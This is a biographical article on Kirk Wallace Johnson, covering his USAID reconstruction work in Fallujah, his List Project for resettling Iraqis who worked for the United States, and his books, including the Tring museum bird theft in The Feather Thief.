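# Kirk Wallace Johnson: Reconstruction Worker, Refugee Advocate and Nonfiction Author

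## Johnson's training and the reconstruction job in Fallujah

Kirk Wallace Johnson is an American author, refugee advocate and former aid worker. In 2005 he coordinated reconstruction work in the Iraqi city of Fallujah for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's main foreign aid agency. In June 2007 he founded the List Project to Resettle Iraqi Allies, a nonprofit that found lawyers for Iraqis whose work for the United States had put them in danger. His nonfiction books are a memoir, *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* (2013), and two works of reporting, *The Feather Thief* (2018) and *The Fishermen and the Dragon* (2022). In 2024 he and two other authors sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books.

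### From Arabic studies to Baghdad

Johnson is from West Chicago, Illinois. He graduated from the University of Chicago in 2002 with a degree in Near Eastern languages and civilizations, according to the American Academy in Berlin, where he was later a fellow. He spent 2002–03 in Egypt on a US government Fulbright grant, studying political Islamism (movements that want Islam to shape the state and its laws), according to his website. He also lived in Syria for a time, and he spoke fluent Arabic when he joined USAID.

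Johnson was twenty-four when he reached Baghdad in January 2005. His publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes him as the only American on USAID's staff there who spoke Arabic. He had opposed the war, but the publisher says he went because he felt a civic duty and wanted to help rebuild the country. The invasion was almost two years old by then, and someone who opposed it could still believe that the United States owed Iraq help with repairs.

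His first post was in public affairs, where he had to find good news about USAID's projects and condense it into a two-page bulletin, the Iraq Daily Update, for officials, journalists, contractors and members of Congress. In *Two Perspectives on the Recent War in Iraq*, a review article on Johnson's memoir and two other books, Beukes (2015) quotes him describing the result as "little scraps of propaganda with tenuous ties to reality". Johnson also came to distrust the official language he had to write in, which he called "USGspeak". Its phrasing let officials claim credit if a project worked and distance themselves if it failed.

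Johnson helped promote a generator as one of the reconstruction's success stories. He later told its history to John Kael Weston, who had known him in Iraq, for The Daily Beast's *We Abandoned Them* (2013). USAID bought the generator from Siemens in 2003 for $50 million, for a new power plant in the northern city of Kirkuk. It weighed 700 tons and could travel only on special 120-tyre trucks, at five miles an hour at most. The route from the Syrian coast crossed a dam on the Euphrates, but Syria, which was under US sanctions, would not let the convoy over, so it went through Jordan towards Anbar province, the most violent part of Iraq. The generator sat near the border for most of 2004 and 2005 while private guards cost about $20,000 a day, or some $7 million over a full year. Three hundred Marines and attack helicopters finally escorted it to Kirkuk, and Johnson flew up in the ambassador's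 helicopter to help present its arrival to the press. Nobody had trained the Iraqi plant workers to run it, and it broke down within months of the ribbon-cutting.

Johnson gave all these figures from memory eight years later. But the weakness that ended the project was already known at the time. That August, the Congressional Research Service (2005), which prepares briefings for Congress, noted a growing concern about whether Iraqis could maintain and pay for the big projects once the Americans handed them over.

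### What the Fallujah job involved

In November 2004 a Marine-led force fought through Fallujah, street by street, to drive out insurgents. It levelled half the city, by Weston's account. The Congressional Research Service found that little rebuilding had begun by mid-December. By mid-March 2005 about 40% of homes reportedly had electricity and a third had running water and sewage. Officials planned to repair clinics and schools next, then start the larger projects that had stalled while insurgents held the city. They expected the whole effort to cost perhaps $120 million to $150 million in American and Iraqi money. They argued that rebuilding mattered as much as the battle, because the Iraqi government would not keep hold of a city it left in ruins.

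USAID had a smaller role in the reconstruction than the Defense Department. Congress had appropriated nearly $29 billion for rebuilding Iraq by the end of 2005, according to *Iraq*, a later briefing from the same service (Tarnoff, 2006). The largest appropriation was $18.4 billion for the 2004 financial year. USAID managed about $3 billion of that, and the Defense Department and its contracting office managed most of the rest. USAID had the widest range of work, including public health, farming, schools and local government, as well as a $1.8 billion construction contract with the engineering company Bechtel.

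The agency hired large contractors to do the building, they hired smaller ones, and its own staff were supposed to oversee the results. Johnson told Weston that USAID was "essentially a contract-oversight organization", and not a strong one. He remembered meetings at which two USAID officials faced twenty from Bechtel, with another twenty Bechtel lawyers on the telephone. He estimated that the company's overhead and security took 30 to 50 cents of every dollar. The State Department's estimate of 16 to 22% was for security alone, across all reconstruction, so it can't be used to check his.

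Johnson moved to Fallujah hoping to do something more tangible than write bulletins. Beukes, citing the memoir, gives his title as "regional coordinator for reconstruction in Fallujah". The word "coordinator" worried him because he had learned in Baghdad how little it could mean. His website uses "first coordinator for reconstruction", and Weston, who met him in the city in mid-2005, calls him the USAID representative. These later descriptions are compatible, since "first" only means that nobody had held the post before. The radio station KCRW writes in its guest biography that he "coordinated the reconstruction of Fallujah for USAID", which overstates his role if it is taken to mean the whole city. USAID had committed roughly $15 million to projects there before he arrived, about a tenth of what officials expected the rebuilding to cost.

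The Marines Johnson worked beside could spend money faster than USAID. Under the Commander's Emergency Response Program, officers could give small grants to dig a well or paint a school, with very little paperwork. By the end of 2004 they had paid for more than 36,300 such projects across Iraq, at an average of about $18,000 each. USAID spent its money through contractors who reported to Baghdad. In a late 2005 account of its Iraq programmes, the agency acknowledged that "military patrols do much of the project monitoring".

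Iraqi officials were meant to help choose the projects the Americans paid for. In 2005 the US embassy encouraged each province to set up a committee of local and national representatives, who would pick projects together with a team of embassy and USAID staff. The embassy set aside $241 million for these projects nationwide, two-thirds of it to go through USAID programmes. In August the Congressional Research Service still described the partnership only as an intention. James Stephenson, who had run USAID's Iraq mission for 13 months in 2004 and 2005, complained in The Foreign Service Journal (2006) that the central government was slow to pay the compensation it had agreed for homes and businesses destroyed in the fighting. He was writing about several cities, but Fallujah was probably among those that needed the payments most.

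Johnson depended on Iraqis for his daily work and went about the city with Iraqi translators, on streets where insurgents planted bombs. He spoke Arabic but still needed them, because foreign aid staff could not move around and talk to residents as they would have in another country. Many of his American colleagues seem to have thought little of the Iraqis they relied on. At his welcome briefing in Baghdad, the supervisor of the office's 90 Iraqi employees said that their names were hard to remember and recommended calling them all Ahmed or Mohammad. These employees hid their USAID badges in their shoes on the way home because the badges could get them killed.

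### The rubble project

Nobody from USAID had ever gone to Fallujah to check on the $15 million. The mission in Baghdad relied on one- or two-page reports that the main contractors occasionally emailed. Johnson therefore began with a small audit, visiting projects listed as complete to see what was there. "There was waste or fraud in nearly every project I looked at," he wrote in the memoir.

The worst case Beukes reports was a rubble-clearing programme. USAID had already put millions of dollars into it when Johnson concluded that it was fictitious.

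Such a project could easily win approval because American commanders in 2004 and 2005 wanted jobs for young men who might otherwise join the insurgency, and USAID could supply them. Writing about Baghdad in The Foreign Service Journal, Stephenson recalled that the agency had promised the Army work for 40,000 people a month and at times employed more than 60,000. Fallujah had plenty of rubble, and clearing it takes many workers and little skill. The work is also easy to fake, since there is nothing to inspect afterwards except a clear street. Even honest clean-up work could go wrong. Peter Van Buren, who worked on the State Department's reconstruction teams, told the Bay Area radio station KALW (2011) that they had paid so well for picking up litter that several shops closed because their owners earned more as rubbish collectors.

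Johnson wanted to shut the rubble programme down, but he would have had to tell the officials responsible in Baghdad that a project which had earned them favour with the Pentagon did not exist. They had good reason not to want to hear this, because once the agency admitted to one fake, its inspector general might start looking through the rest of their work. Johnson decided that he could ask for the programme to end only if he had something better to replace it. He found a scheme to clear irrigation canals, which would presumably also have paid a lot of men to dig, but would have left farmers with water. Beukes gives no budget for the canals and says only that the rubble programme's was in the "millions".

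Johnson is the only source for the audit, the fake project and the plan to replace it. Weston, an independent witness, confirms that Johnson was in Fallujah and oversaw projects there. He admired the memoir but does not claim to have seen the rubble accounts. Beukes takes the story from the memoir and asks whether Fallujah was the exception or the rule.

Other sources support at least the setting of Johnson's account. USAID's remark about military patrols fits his claim that its staff did not inspect the work. The Congressional Research Service, in discussing the rebuilding of cities after battles, mentioned complaints of corruption and of overpayment for poor work, though it had just named Najaf, not Fallujah. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, the auditor Congress established to oversee the spending, found that USAID's earliest projects were running about 20% over their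 original estimates. A sample of later projects, from USAID and the Defense Department's contracting office, suggested overruns of 50 to 85%. These figures show that costs were out of control, probably in part because of security, but they do not show fraud and are not about Fallujah.

The story is also somewhat more credible because Johnson does not present himself especially favorably in it. By his own account, he found a fake project worth millions and, instead of reporting it at once, looked for a tactful way to replace it with a real one. If he had invented the episode, he would more likely have made himself the whistleblower. But the scale of the fraud is still his estimate alone, made in a city where it was dangerous to move around to check anything and published in a book that argues for a cause.

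### The end of the posting

The canal scheme did not continue after Johnson left Iraq. In late December 2005, on a short holiday in the Dominican Republic, he walked out of his hotel window in a dissociative state that he attributes to post-traumatic stress, and broke his wrists, jaw, nose and skull. The prologue to his memoir, which the bookseller Powell's reprints, opens with the surgery on 29 December. He spent most of the following year recovering from his injuries and depression, and did not return to Fallujah.

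USAID sent nobody to replace him. He later learned that the canal project had failed and that its money had gone back to rubble removal, and he wrote that nothing remained despite all his efforts.

These details also come from Johnson, but the Congressional Research Service had described the general problem four months before his injury: American officials stayed in Iraq only briefly, and what they knew left with them. In Fallujah, only Johnson knew, or believed, that the rubble project was a sham, and he had held off telling the people who paid for it. Once he was in hospital, they had no reason to stop paying. His caution had kept the canal plan going while he was there to push it, but it also made the plan depend entirely on him. A formal complaint might have lost him his superiors' cooperation, but it would at least have left a record for someone else to follow up.

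His employment ended just as loosely, because USAID forgot about him. When he visited its Washington headquarters in 2007, by then as a critic, an official warned him that his contract barred him from publishing anything without clearance. In *The List*, an extract from the memoir, Johnson (2013) recalls replying that the contract on the desk was not his and that he no longer worked there anyway: "I was never fired and never resigned".

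## The List Project and the resettlement of Iraqis who worked for the United States

In November 2006 Johnson was living at his aunt's house in Boston, out of money and applying to law schools, when Yaghdan Hameid emailed him for help. Hameid had worked on education projects for USAID in Baghdad. A militia member from his street had spotted him leaving the Green Zone, the fortified district where the Americans worked. The next morning Hameid found a severed dog's head at his house, with a note saying that his own head would be next. Johnson told The Daily Beast that USAID offered Hameid two weeks of unpaid leave to sort out the problem.

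Johnson didn't help at first either. He admits in *The List* that he read the email in ten seconds and went back to his applications. Two weeks later, an Australian former colleague mentioned that she was raising money for Hameid. Johnson was so ashamed that he stayed up until four in the morning listing people who might help.

The Los Angeles Times published Johnson's op-ed, "Safeguarding Our Allies", on 15 December 2006. Within days, three out of four emails in his inbox were in Arabic. Some came from people he had known at USAID, but many more came from strangers who had worked for the Army, the State Department or American contractors. He typed their names into a spreadsheet because he did not know what else to do. He also looked for his old colleagues. The Christian Science Monitor's *The List Project* reported that 50 of them, roughly half, had fled Iraq or gone into hiding, while The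 List Project's *Our Mission* states that nearly 70% had become refugees.

In February 2007 Johnson took the list to the State Department's refugee bureau, which promised to give the names priority. George Packer wrote about the list in The New Yorker the next month, and hundreds more names came in. Some came from American officials who had no better way to help their staff. The USAID official who had tried to stop Johnson from publishing followed him to the lift and handed him a card with an Iraqi woman's name on it. In Geneva a diplomat drove him half an hour to a Chinese restaurant to slip him two names that he already had.

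Johnson launched the List Project on 20 June 2007, World Refugee Day, with the law firms Holland & Knight, Mayer Brown and Proskauer Rose. He was living on very little, and in early 2008 the project had enough money from a philanthropic couple and the Tides Foundation to run for seven more months. He had hired three Iraqis, all former USAID colleagues who had received threats.

### How a case moved

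Johnson's list included only Iraqis who had worked for Americans. Militias were also killing Christians, doctors and professors, but he told the American lawyers' magazine *ABA Journal* for "The Forgotten", a 2008 cover story, that adding them would make the list unmanageable. Each entry gave the applicant's date of birth, contact details for the applicant and any American supervisors, and a summary of the death threats. Johnson complained that State Department officials kept losing their copies of the list. In March 2008 the department's coordinator for Iraqi refugees, James Foley, told a House subcommittee that compiling the names of former Iraqi employees would take months. As Foley spoke, the chairman's staff piled up folders from Johnson's list in front of him.

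Each case then needed a lawyer who would work for free. Mayer Brown emailed its offices expecting about a dozen volunteers, and 80 came forward. In 2008 there were still only about 150 lawyers for 1,000 Iraqis. By August 2011 there were more than 250, according to PRI's *List Lives Left Hanging* (2011), and five more firms had joined.

How Iraqis could apply for resettlement depended largely on where they were. Until March 2008 they could not apply for American visas inside Iraq, and even US embassy employees had to flee first. The List Project assigned Holland & Knight the applicants who had already left, about 65% of the list. These applicants mostly used the refugee admissions programme, which meant registering with the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), persuading its interviewer that they had good reason to fear going home, and then waiting for American interviews. The Special Immigrant Visa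 (SIV) depended on employment and first required approval from the chief of mission, the senior American diplomat in the country. Eric Blinderman of Proskauer Rose, who worked with people still inside Iraq, used whatever other routes he could find, including medical visas and an academic fellowship for a judge.

The lawyers had to prove that the client had worked for the Americans and that someone wanted to kill him for it. They tracked down former supervisors who had scattered across the world, and they collected threat letters, records of torture and police statements that the client had no arrest record. Sometimes clients had destroyed their proof to protect themselves. In 2009 Johnson met an interpreter whom militiamen had thrown into the boot of a car because they took him for a Sunni. He had his American badge in his sock, so he broke it into pieces and swallowed it. A year later he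 was stuck in the visa process without a badge to show.

Lawyers had no guaranteed right to attend a refugee interview abroad, so they prepared their clients beforehand. In June 2008 Christopher Nugent, who ran Holland & Knight's share of the cases, testified before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US government body. *Testimony of Christopher Nugent* (2008) describes how one lawyer helped a client set out events in order and then rehearsed the questions with him by telephone. Some questions were traps. Blinderman said an interviewer would typically ask whether an applicant would return to Baghdad to help his dying mother, and that the only correct answer was no, because a yes suggested the applicant was not really afraid.

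A father who paid ransom for his kidnapped son could also lose his visa, because the Department of Homeland Security treated ransom as support for terrorists. Johnson attacked the law behind this rule in a New York Times op-ed in April 2007, and by the following year the department was granting exemptions case by case.

Security checks came near the end of the process. Basma Zaiber, a former USAID colleague whom Johnson hired in 2007, said in The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Broken Trust Resettling Iraqis Left Behind After War* (2013) that the checks could take two or three years and that a refusal might give no reason beyond a tick in a box marked "other".

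The project's volunteers around the country helped Iraqis who reached the United States with CVs and furniture, and it sent children monthly parcels of books and school supplies for their first year. The List Project also worked with Upwardly Global, a nonprofit that finds skilled jobs for refugees. Hameid and his wife moved in with Johnson's parents in West Chicago and then stayed in the Chicago suburbs. WBEZ's *Iraqi refugee flees death threats and builds life in Chicago* describes them living there with a young child. They became American citizens around early 2013.

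### Hayder Hazim's wait

Hayder Hazim interpreted for the 82nd Airborne Division in Baghdad. In August 2003 he was dragging a wounded American sergeant to safety during an ambush when gunfire hit him, and he lost his right leg. The contractor that employed him initially refused to pay for his treatment, so Army doctors treated him and made him a prosthetic leg. After attackers threw a grenade into his house, he took his family to Jordan at the end of 2003 and applied for American visas. On 15 October 2007 he emailed the List Project from Amman to say that he had no home, work or income. He landed in Roanoke, Virginia, in April 2008 with his wife and their son Ali. Ali hid under the bed when fire engines passed because his parents had taught him to hide from sirens.

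Hazim arrived only six months after his email, and the project may well have helped. But he had already waited almost four years when he wrote, and for most of that time no lawyer could have got him in as a refugee. A UNHCR officer told ABA Journal that between 2003 and 2006 the United States did not admit Iraqi refugees, even those in danger for supporting it. Hazim was also lucky in his connections, since his father's friend Ronald Dwight, a well-placed Republican lawyer, had recommended him to the embassy in Jordan for a job, though the embassy never replied.

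Most people on the list were still waiting when Hazim arrived. By June 2008 Holland & Knight had handled 198 cases, covering 684 people, and in 31 of those cases a family or individual had reached the United States. Nugent blamed slow responses from UNHCR and Homeland Security and said he had found no workable way to speed up emergency cases. One man had paid a ransom for his son and fled with his family. He had been waiting since August 2006 and had received only one interview, and his lawyer thought UNHCR had lost his file. When his money ran out, he went back to Iraq alone. Nugent was careful to call such cases exceptions, but he was also asking the agencies to cooperate, which gave him a reason to soften his criticism.

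### The 2008 law and the visas nobody used

Congress tried to fix the problem with the Refugee Crisis in Iraq Act, which Senator Edward Kennedy led and which passed as part of the defence bill for 2008. It provided 5,000 Special Immigrant Visas (SIVs) a year for five years and let some Iraqis apply for resettlement without leaving Iraq. Johnson's list then had about 1,000 names, and he remembers collapsing onto his couch and thinking that he had won.

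Five years later, with the programme about to expire, he told The Daily Beast that roughly 15,000 of the visas were unused, and within days told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that the number was about 17,000. By these estimates, which are not an official count, the government had issued between 8,000 and 10,000 visas, or at most 2,000 a year against a quota of 5,000, so the quota was not what limited the number issued. Johnson also said that issuing the rest would take about 15 years at the current pace. That is only about 1,000 a year, so either the pace had fallen sharply or one of his figures was imprecise.

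In November 2011 a State Department representative told refugee groups that 35,000 people who had applied at the Baghdad embassy were waiting for interviews. Johnson had given the department a binder of 500 names at the start of that year and flagged the 50 most urgent. Nine months later, about ten of the 50 had visas. By 2013 an ordinary applicant in Baghdad could expect to wait two years for a first interview.

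One applicant, whom Johnson calls Omar, drove a forklift at an American base in Kirkuk. He applied in June 2011 with six or seven letters of recommendation. For a year he sent increasingly desperate emails, attaching the death threats he had received, and officials replied with form letters or asked for documents he had already sent. He was beheaded in the summer of 2012, while still waiting. His emails later reached Johnson, and the radio programme This American Life built half of an episode, *Taking Names*, around them in June 2013. About two weeks after the broadcast, Omar's widow and young son flew to the United States. This American Life's *Update about "Omar" from Taking Names* (2013) carried a List Project statement crediting the lawyers at Mayer Brown. The publicity probably helped too, since Johnson has said the State Department often changed its position once a case embarrassed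 it.

### Security and the Guam option

The government mainly attributed the delays to security. On 4 November 2011, Samantha Power, who handled the issue at the National Security Council, told Johnson and other advocates that officials were relying on highly classified material and that the earlier screening system "wasn't recognizing the threat". Johnson answered that calling something "intelligence" did not make it smart, and that the Bush administration had made the same excuses. Power objected and said the administration would do nothing to endanger the country.

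Johnson argued that these were the most thoroughly documented refugees in the world. The Americans had scanned their eyes and fingerprints, given many of them polygraph tests, and trusted them to live and work beside soldiers. That history is good evidence of who they were but weaker evidence that they posed no risk, because someone who passed a check in 2005 could have changed sides by 2011. Nobody outside the government could judge Power's evidence.

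As far as Zaiber could tell, the security check began only after the interviews, and applicants spent the first year or more waiting for their employment to be confirmed and for an appointment. Classified threats therefore can't explain that part of the delay.

Johnson wanted the government to move people first and screen them afterwards. He called this the Guam option, after the American island territory in the Pacific. The military had used Guam for tens of thousands of Vietnamese in 1975. In 1996 it flew more than 7,000 Iraqis out within a couple of weeks and processed them at its base on the island, which took 90 days on average. It later took 12,000 Kosovo Albanians straight to Fort Dix in New Jersey. Britain, Denmark, Poland and Australia had evacuated their own Iraqi interpreters once it was clear that killers were targeting them.

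The plan is attractive because it keeps the security check but removes the danger of waiting for it. It is less clear where to send anyone who fails the check on Guam. Power objected on other grounds, saying the State Department could already move people from Baghdad to Jordan very quickly. Johnson knew of 50 people whose cases could test her claim, and the department had moved none of them.

Johnson took the argument to The New York Times as the last troops were leaving. In *Goodbye and good luck*, the version reprinted by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, he wrote that officials who heard about Guam either looked blank or told him that "9/11 changed everything". He had started telling Iraqis who wrote to him not to count on America. The White House stopped inviting him to meetings.

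Public Radio East's *Is the US Abandoning Iraqis Who Helped During the War* (2014) reported that Johnson submitted 110 more names in June 2014, as order in Iraq was breaking down again. He said the embassy's process was "frozen". In a statement published in WBUR's *Is The U.S. Abandoning Iraqis Who Helped During The War?* (2014), the State Department replied that it was holding no interviews in Iraq, but that refugee processing continued in Jordan and people who had finished every step were still leaving Baghdad. This did little to rebut Johnson's claim as it applied to people in Baghdad who had not yet been interviewed.

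### How many people the project resettled

The count was 20 in February 2008 and more than 1,500 by September 2013. The List Project later gave "nearly 2,500", and elsewhere "over 2,500". A more recent biography of Johnson from USC CCLP, a centre at the University of Southern California, gives "more than 2,000", and other descriptions just say "thousands". The lower figure is safer to use, since all of these seem to come from Johnson or the project and none has a breakdown.

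The totals almost certainly include family members. Holland & Knight's first 31 successful cases brought in 92 people, about three per case. At that rate, 2,500 people would be about 800 cases.

It is harder to say how many would have reached the United States without the project, though some surely would have, because applicants without a lawyer also got visas. The project's clearest contribution came early, when the government had no list of its own former employees and no working way for them to ask for help. Kelly Ryan, a State Department official responsible for refugees, more or less conceded this in 2008 when she welcomed Johnson's work, particularly in the period before Iraqis could contact the department. After that, the lawyers helped mainly by preparing better applications and following up on them. Nugent believed this greatly improved a client's chances, which is plausible, but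 nobody compared his clients with similar people who applied alone.

### The memoir and the documentary

Scribner published *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* in September 2013 and the paperback in 2014. The title comes from a remark by Henry Kissinger about South Vietnam, which an Iraqi colleague on the run had emailed to Johnson. Johnson argues that the United States praised its Iraqi employees while they were useful, then treated them as possible terrorists when they needed its help. He tells much of the story through Iraqis, including Hameid and his wife Haifa, and quotes Omar's emails at length to show the wait as Omar experienced it.

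Reviewers praised the book. Simon & Schuster quotes Michiko Kakutani of The New York Times calling it "devastating", and The Dish's *Leaving Our Iraqi Allies Behind* (2014) quotes Neve Gordon, who found the book a "poignant story about bureaucratic red tape and lies". John Kael Weston, who knew Johnson in Fallujah, praised it in The Daily Beast as one of the few American books on the wars since 2001 that give Iraqis a voice.

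Johnson is less consistent about whether the obstruction was deliberate. He found a 1940 cable in which Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, explained how consuls could keep refugees out by postponing their visas indefinitely, and he called it a blueprint for the modern State Department. Yet on The Kojo Nnamdi Show he blamed the failure on apathy. He has no similar document for Iraq. The closest is an anonymous email, read out by the host, in which a State Department employee wrote that some officials had held up Afghan visas partly because they disagreed with the programme. Apathy fits the Iraqi evidence better, though an applicant would have had trouble distinguishing it from deliberate obstruction.

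Beth Murphy's documentary *The List*, which opened at the Tribeca festival in April 2012, follows Johnson and several of the Iraqis he tried to help. Murphy used interviews only with people who had already resettled safely, because showing the others could have got them killed. This was responsible, but it tilts the film towards successful cases. Johnson's memoir, by contrast, ends with a chapter about Omar.

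### Afghanistan and *Last Flight*

By 2013 Afghans were writing to Johnson as well. One had worked for the Americans for 11 years and had more than 55 letters of recommendation. Johnson said that the US ambassador gave the man an award in April 2013, and that about 60 days later the government refused him a visa over "derogatory information", with no right of appeal. Johnson expected the Afghans to fare far worse than the Iraqis.

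He has since written a screenplay about the fall of Kabul in 2021, *Last Flight*, in which he is a character. BB.LV's *Benedict Cumberbatch to Star in the Dramatic Thriller 'The Last Flight'* (2026) reported in February that Cumberbatch would star and Babak Anvari would direct. In the synopsis from Protagonist Pictures, a young Afghan called Ali tries to get his family onto the last flight out, with only Johnson, 7,000 miles away, to guide him. Production was planned to start in May 2026, according to MWN Lifestyle. The synopsis of a thriller is poor evidence of what Johnson did during the real evacuation, and it does not include the number of people he helped.

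The Iraqi SIV no longer takes new applicants. According to the State Department's *Special Immigrant Visas for Iraqis*, the deadline for the first step passed on 30 September 2014, and the programme will end once the government has issued the last of 2,500 visas made available that January. Afghan and Iraqi applicants who were still waiting brought a class action against the government in 2018.

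## Investigating and writing The Feather Thief and The Fishermen and the Dragon

Johnson took up fly-fishing to escape the strain of his refugee work. On a river in New Mexico in 2011, his guide, Spencer Seim, took a salmon fly out of his tackle box. It was about an inch and a half long, with strips of emerald, yellow and ruby feather from ten or twelve exotic species. Johnson had only seen drab trout flies before. Seim told him that a young man had recently broken into a British museum and stolen hundreds of birds for feathers like these, because he wanted to buy a golden flute. Johnson recalls freezing mid-cast in *The Feather Heist*, a This American Life episode based on the book that followed.

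### The theft at Tring

The thief was Edwin Rist, an American who started tying flies at about ten and was famous among other tiers by 16. These tiers reproduce Victorian salmon flies from old manuals, written when traders were shipping huge quantities of feathers to Britain for women's hats. One recipe, the Durham Ranger, calls for feathers from a South American red-ruffed fruitcrow, a Central American cotinga, an ostrich, a jungle cock and a blue macaw. Catching salmon doesn't require these feathers. Johnson says a chocolate wrapper on a hook will work, and modern tiers mostly make the flies for show.

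Many of the birds are now rare or protected, so few of their feathers reach the market legally. As a teenager, Rist kept losing eBay auctions to older men with more money. In a review of *The Feather Thief* for the ornithology journal *The Auk*, Paul (2018) writes that a single skin could be worth thousands of dollars.

Britain's Natural History Museum keeps its birds at Tring, a small town north of London. Audubon puts the collection at almost 750,000 specimens from about 95% of the world's bird species. They include thousands of study skins, which are birds preserved for research, each with a label recording where and when it was collected. Rist was studying at the Royal Academy of Music in London when he talked his way into the collection in November 2008, claiming he needed photographs for a friend's thesis. On 23 June 2009 he played a concert, took a train to Tring and climbed the museum's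 back wall. He had dropped his glass cutter on the way, so he broke a window with a rock.

He left with 299 skins in a suitcase. Most were adult males, according to Smithsonian Magazine, because the females and young birds are drab. He took 47 of the museum's 48 red-ruffed fruitcrows and missed the last only because it was wedged at the back of the tray. Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, had collected at least five of the stolen birds of paradise.

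The museum took 35 days to notice the theft, and the town's security cameras kept footage for only 28 days. The morning after the break-in, police and staff found the broken window, checked valuable items such as Darwin's finches and decided that nothing was missing. Rist had signed the visitors' book in his own name and was selling the birds on eBay as FlutePlayer1988, but nobody connected him to the theft until a fly-tier saw a suspicious skin at a festival in the Netherlands. Rist confessed as soon as the police reached his flat, a year after the break-in.

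The police seized 174 skins, and Rist had removed the labels from 72 of them. This did almost as much damage as losing the birds. Scientists can use old specimens to track changes such as rising mercury levels, as MPR News' *A weird-but-true story takes flight in 'The Feather Thief'* (2018) explains, but only if they know when and where each bird lived. Johnson allows that somebody may find a way to match loose feathers to particular birds, but he considers the feathers scientifically worthless for now.

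Rist faced up to 10 years in prison for burglary and 14 for selling stolen goods. Before sentencing, his lawyers brought in a psychologist, who diagnosed him with Asperger's syndrome. The judge said the crime deserved a long prison term, but that an appeal court would probably overturn one because of an earlier case involving Asperger's. Rist received a one-year suspended sentence and a fine of about $205,000. Paul reports that Rist paid only a small fraction of the fine.

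### Johnson's search for the missing birds

The guilty plea ended the police investigation, although more than a third of the skins had not turned up in Rist's flat. Johnson kept seeing birds on fly-tying forums that looked like Tring's. He told WBUR (2018) that he felt obliged to hunt for the missing skins because the theft had left a huge gap in the scientific record.

Johnson started at a fly-tying trade show in a New Jersey hotel, posing as a customer. When he admitted that he might write about the theft, a man tying flies at a booth warned him not to anger a small, close community. After Fallujah, Johnson did not find the warning very frightening, and it made him more interested. He later interviewed more than 50 fly tiers.

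Rist refused to see Johnson for three years, then agreed at about a week's notice. Johnson and his wife flew to Düsseldorf, where Rist was playing in an ensemble, and hired a bodyguard to sit in the hotel corridor. The interview lasted eight hours. Rist was friendly, said that the police had taken everything, and suggested that the museum had never known how many birds it had. Johnson had brought the museum's inventory and read it aloud. Rist agreed that it looked thorough but said he did not have the missing birds.

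The police had not seized 125 of the skins. Some of Rist's customers had since returned whole birds, parts of birds and loose feathers. The museum estimated how many skins the pieces added up to, which left 64 missing.

Johnson searched archived web pages for old sales and noticed a second seller, "Goku", offering birds that clearly came from Rist. He drew up a short list of Rist's friends. Richard Prum, a Yale ornithologist who had been trying to interest American wildlife officials in the trade, had saved screenshots of Rist's website before it went offline. The screenshots pointed to Long Nguyen, a fly tier Rist's age who lived in Norway.

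Johnson flew to Oslo to meet Nguyen, half expecting a rich mastermind with birds hidden under the sofa. Nguyen was a young man from a family of Vietnamese refugees who had admired Rist since his teens and had posted adverts for him as a favour. He said he had not known that Rist had stolen the birds, and Rist agrees. But when Johnson questioned him further, Nguyen admitted that he had kept some of the feathers after the arrest. He began to cry, then fetched a binder from his flat. Rist had sent him an estimated 600 to 800 feathers, of which about 100 remained. Some months later Nguyen posted them to the museum in an envelope with no return address.

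Johnson traced two more skins to a buyer in South Africa, who would not give them back, and about 20 possible ones to a man in Montreal, who had already resold them. He allowed for another ten that Nguyen might have sold, which brought the number unaccounted for down to 32. That count is generous, because only the two South African skins definitely came from Tring, and Nguyen disputes Johnson's claim that he admitted receiving ten or more birds. None of the skins Johnson traced went back to the museum. His search did return the feathers from Nguyen's binder, but Johnson himself says that sending back such things is only "a moral victory".

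### Reporter and pursuer

Johnson was reporting on people while also trying to make them give something up. This probably got him further than detachment would have, since the police had stopped looking and Nguyen had not even told his family about the feathers. But it also affected how he judged people. He came away sympathetic to Nguyen, who had cried, and angry with Rist, who seemed to feel no remorse and did not think of himself as a thief. But remorse is poor evidence of who is holding stolen property, and Nguyen, not Rist, turned out to be holding some.

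Johnson's doubts about Rist's Asperger's diagnosis need similar caution. Six hours into the interview, Johnson told Rist that he did not seem like someone with the condition. Rist replied that he had shown no obvious symptoms until he was in the evaluation room, where, he said, "I became exactly what I was supposed to be." He may have meant that he acted the part, or that he recognised himself once a psychologist told him what to look for. Johnson is not a clinician and could not settle this in one conversation. Rist also refused to let This American Life broadcast the recording, so the public has his answers only as Johnson quotes them.

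Rist's preparations are a better reason to question the sentence. He had listed what he needed in a computer file called "PlanforMuseumInvasion", so he evidently knew what he was doing, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

### How scientists and anglers received the book

Viking published *The Feather Thief* in 2018, and scientists welcomed it. Paul called it excellent and said it would pain ornithologists. Paul thought Johnson had included more about Wallace than the story needed, but was glad he had. *Science* ran Christopher Kemp's review under the headline "Irreplaceable avian specimens, ransacked".

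Rist told Johnson that the skins were going to waste because scientists had already extracted the data. The mercury research is a good answer, since the Victorian collectors could not have foreseen it. Tetrapod Zoology's *Kirk W. Johnson’s 2018 The Feather Thief, a Review*, by a zoologist who has worked in the Tring collection, is scathing about the opinions of some of the fly tiers Johnson interviewed.

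The fly-tiers responded most clearly to Johnson's appeal for the return of the birds. With the museum's knowledge, he announced on their main forum that Tring would accept anonymous returns and ask no questions. More than 40 members asked the moderator to delete the post, and it disappeared.

Anglers outside that group could be more sympathetic. *The Feather Thief*, a review in the fly-fishing publication Hatch Magazine, took Johnson's side but found the ending weak because he gives up the search and nobody goes to prison. The reviewer then found feathers from some of the book's protected species on eBay and wondered whether they came from Tring. That was a guess, but the wider problem seems to have continued after Rist's arrest. Johnson told National Geographic (2018) that illegal sales were continuing and that another fly-tier, never publicly identified, had stolen specimens from several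 other museums.

The book was nominated for the Andrew Carnegie Medal and two major crime-writing awards, the Edgar and the Gold Dagger, according to USC CCLP.

### The fight over the Texas bays

In December 2018, Johnson was driving through the Sierra Nevada to a river when he heard Bruce Springsteen's "Galveston Bay", a song in which a white shrimper plans to kill a Vietnamese refugee. He learned that the story was true and spent several years investigating it for his next book, *The Fishermen and the Dragon*, which Viking published in August 2022.

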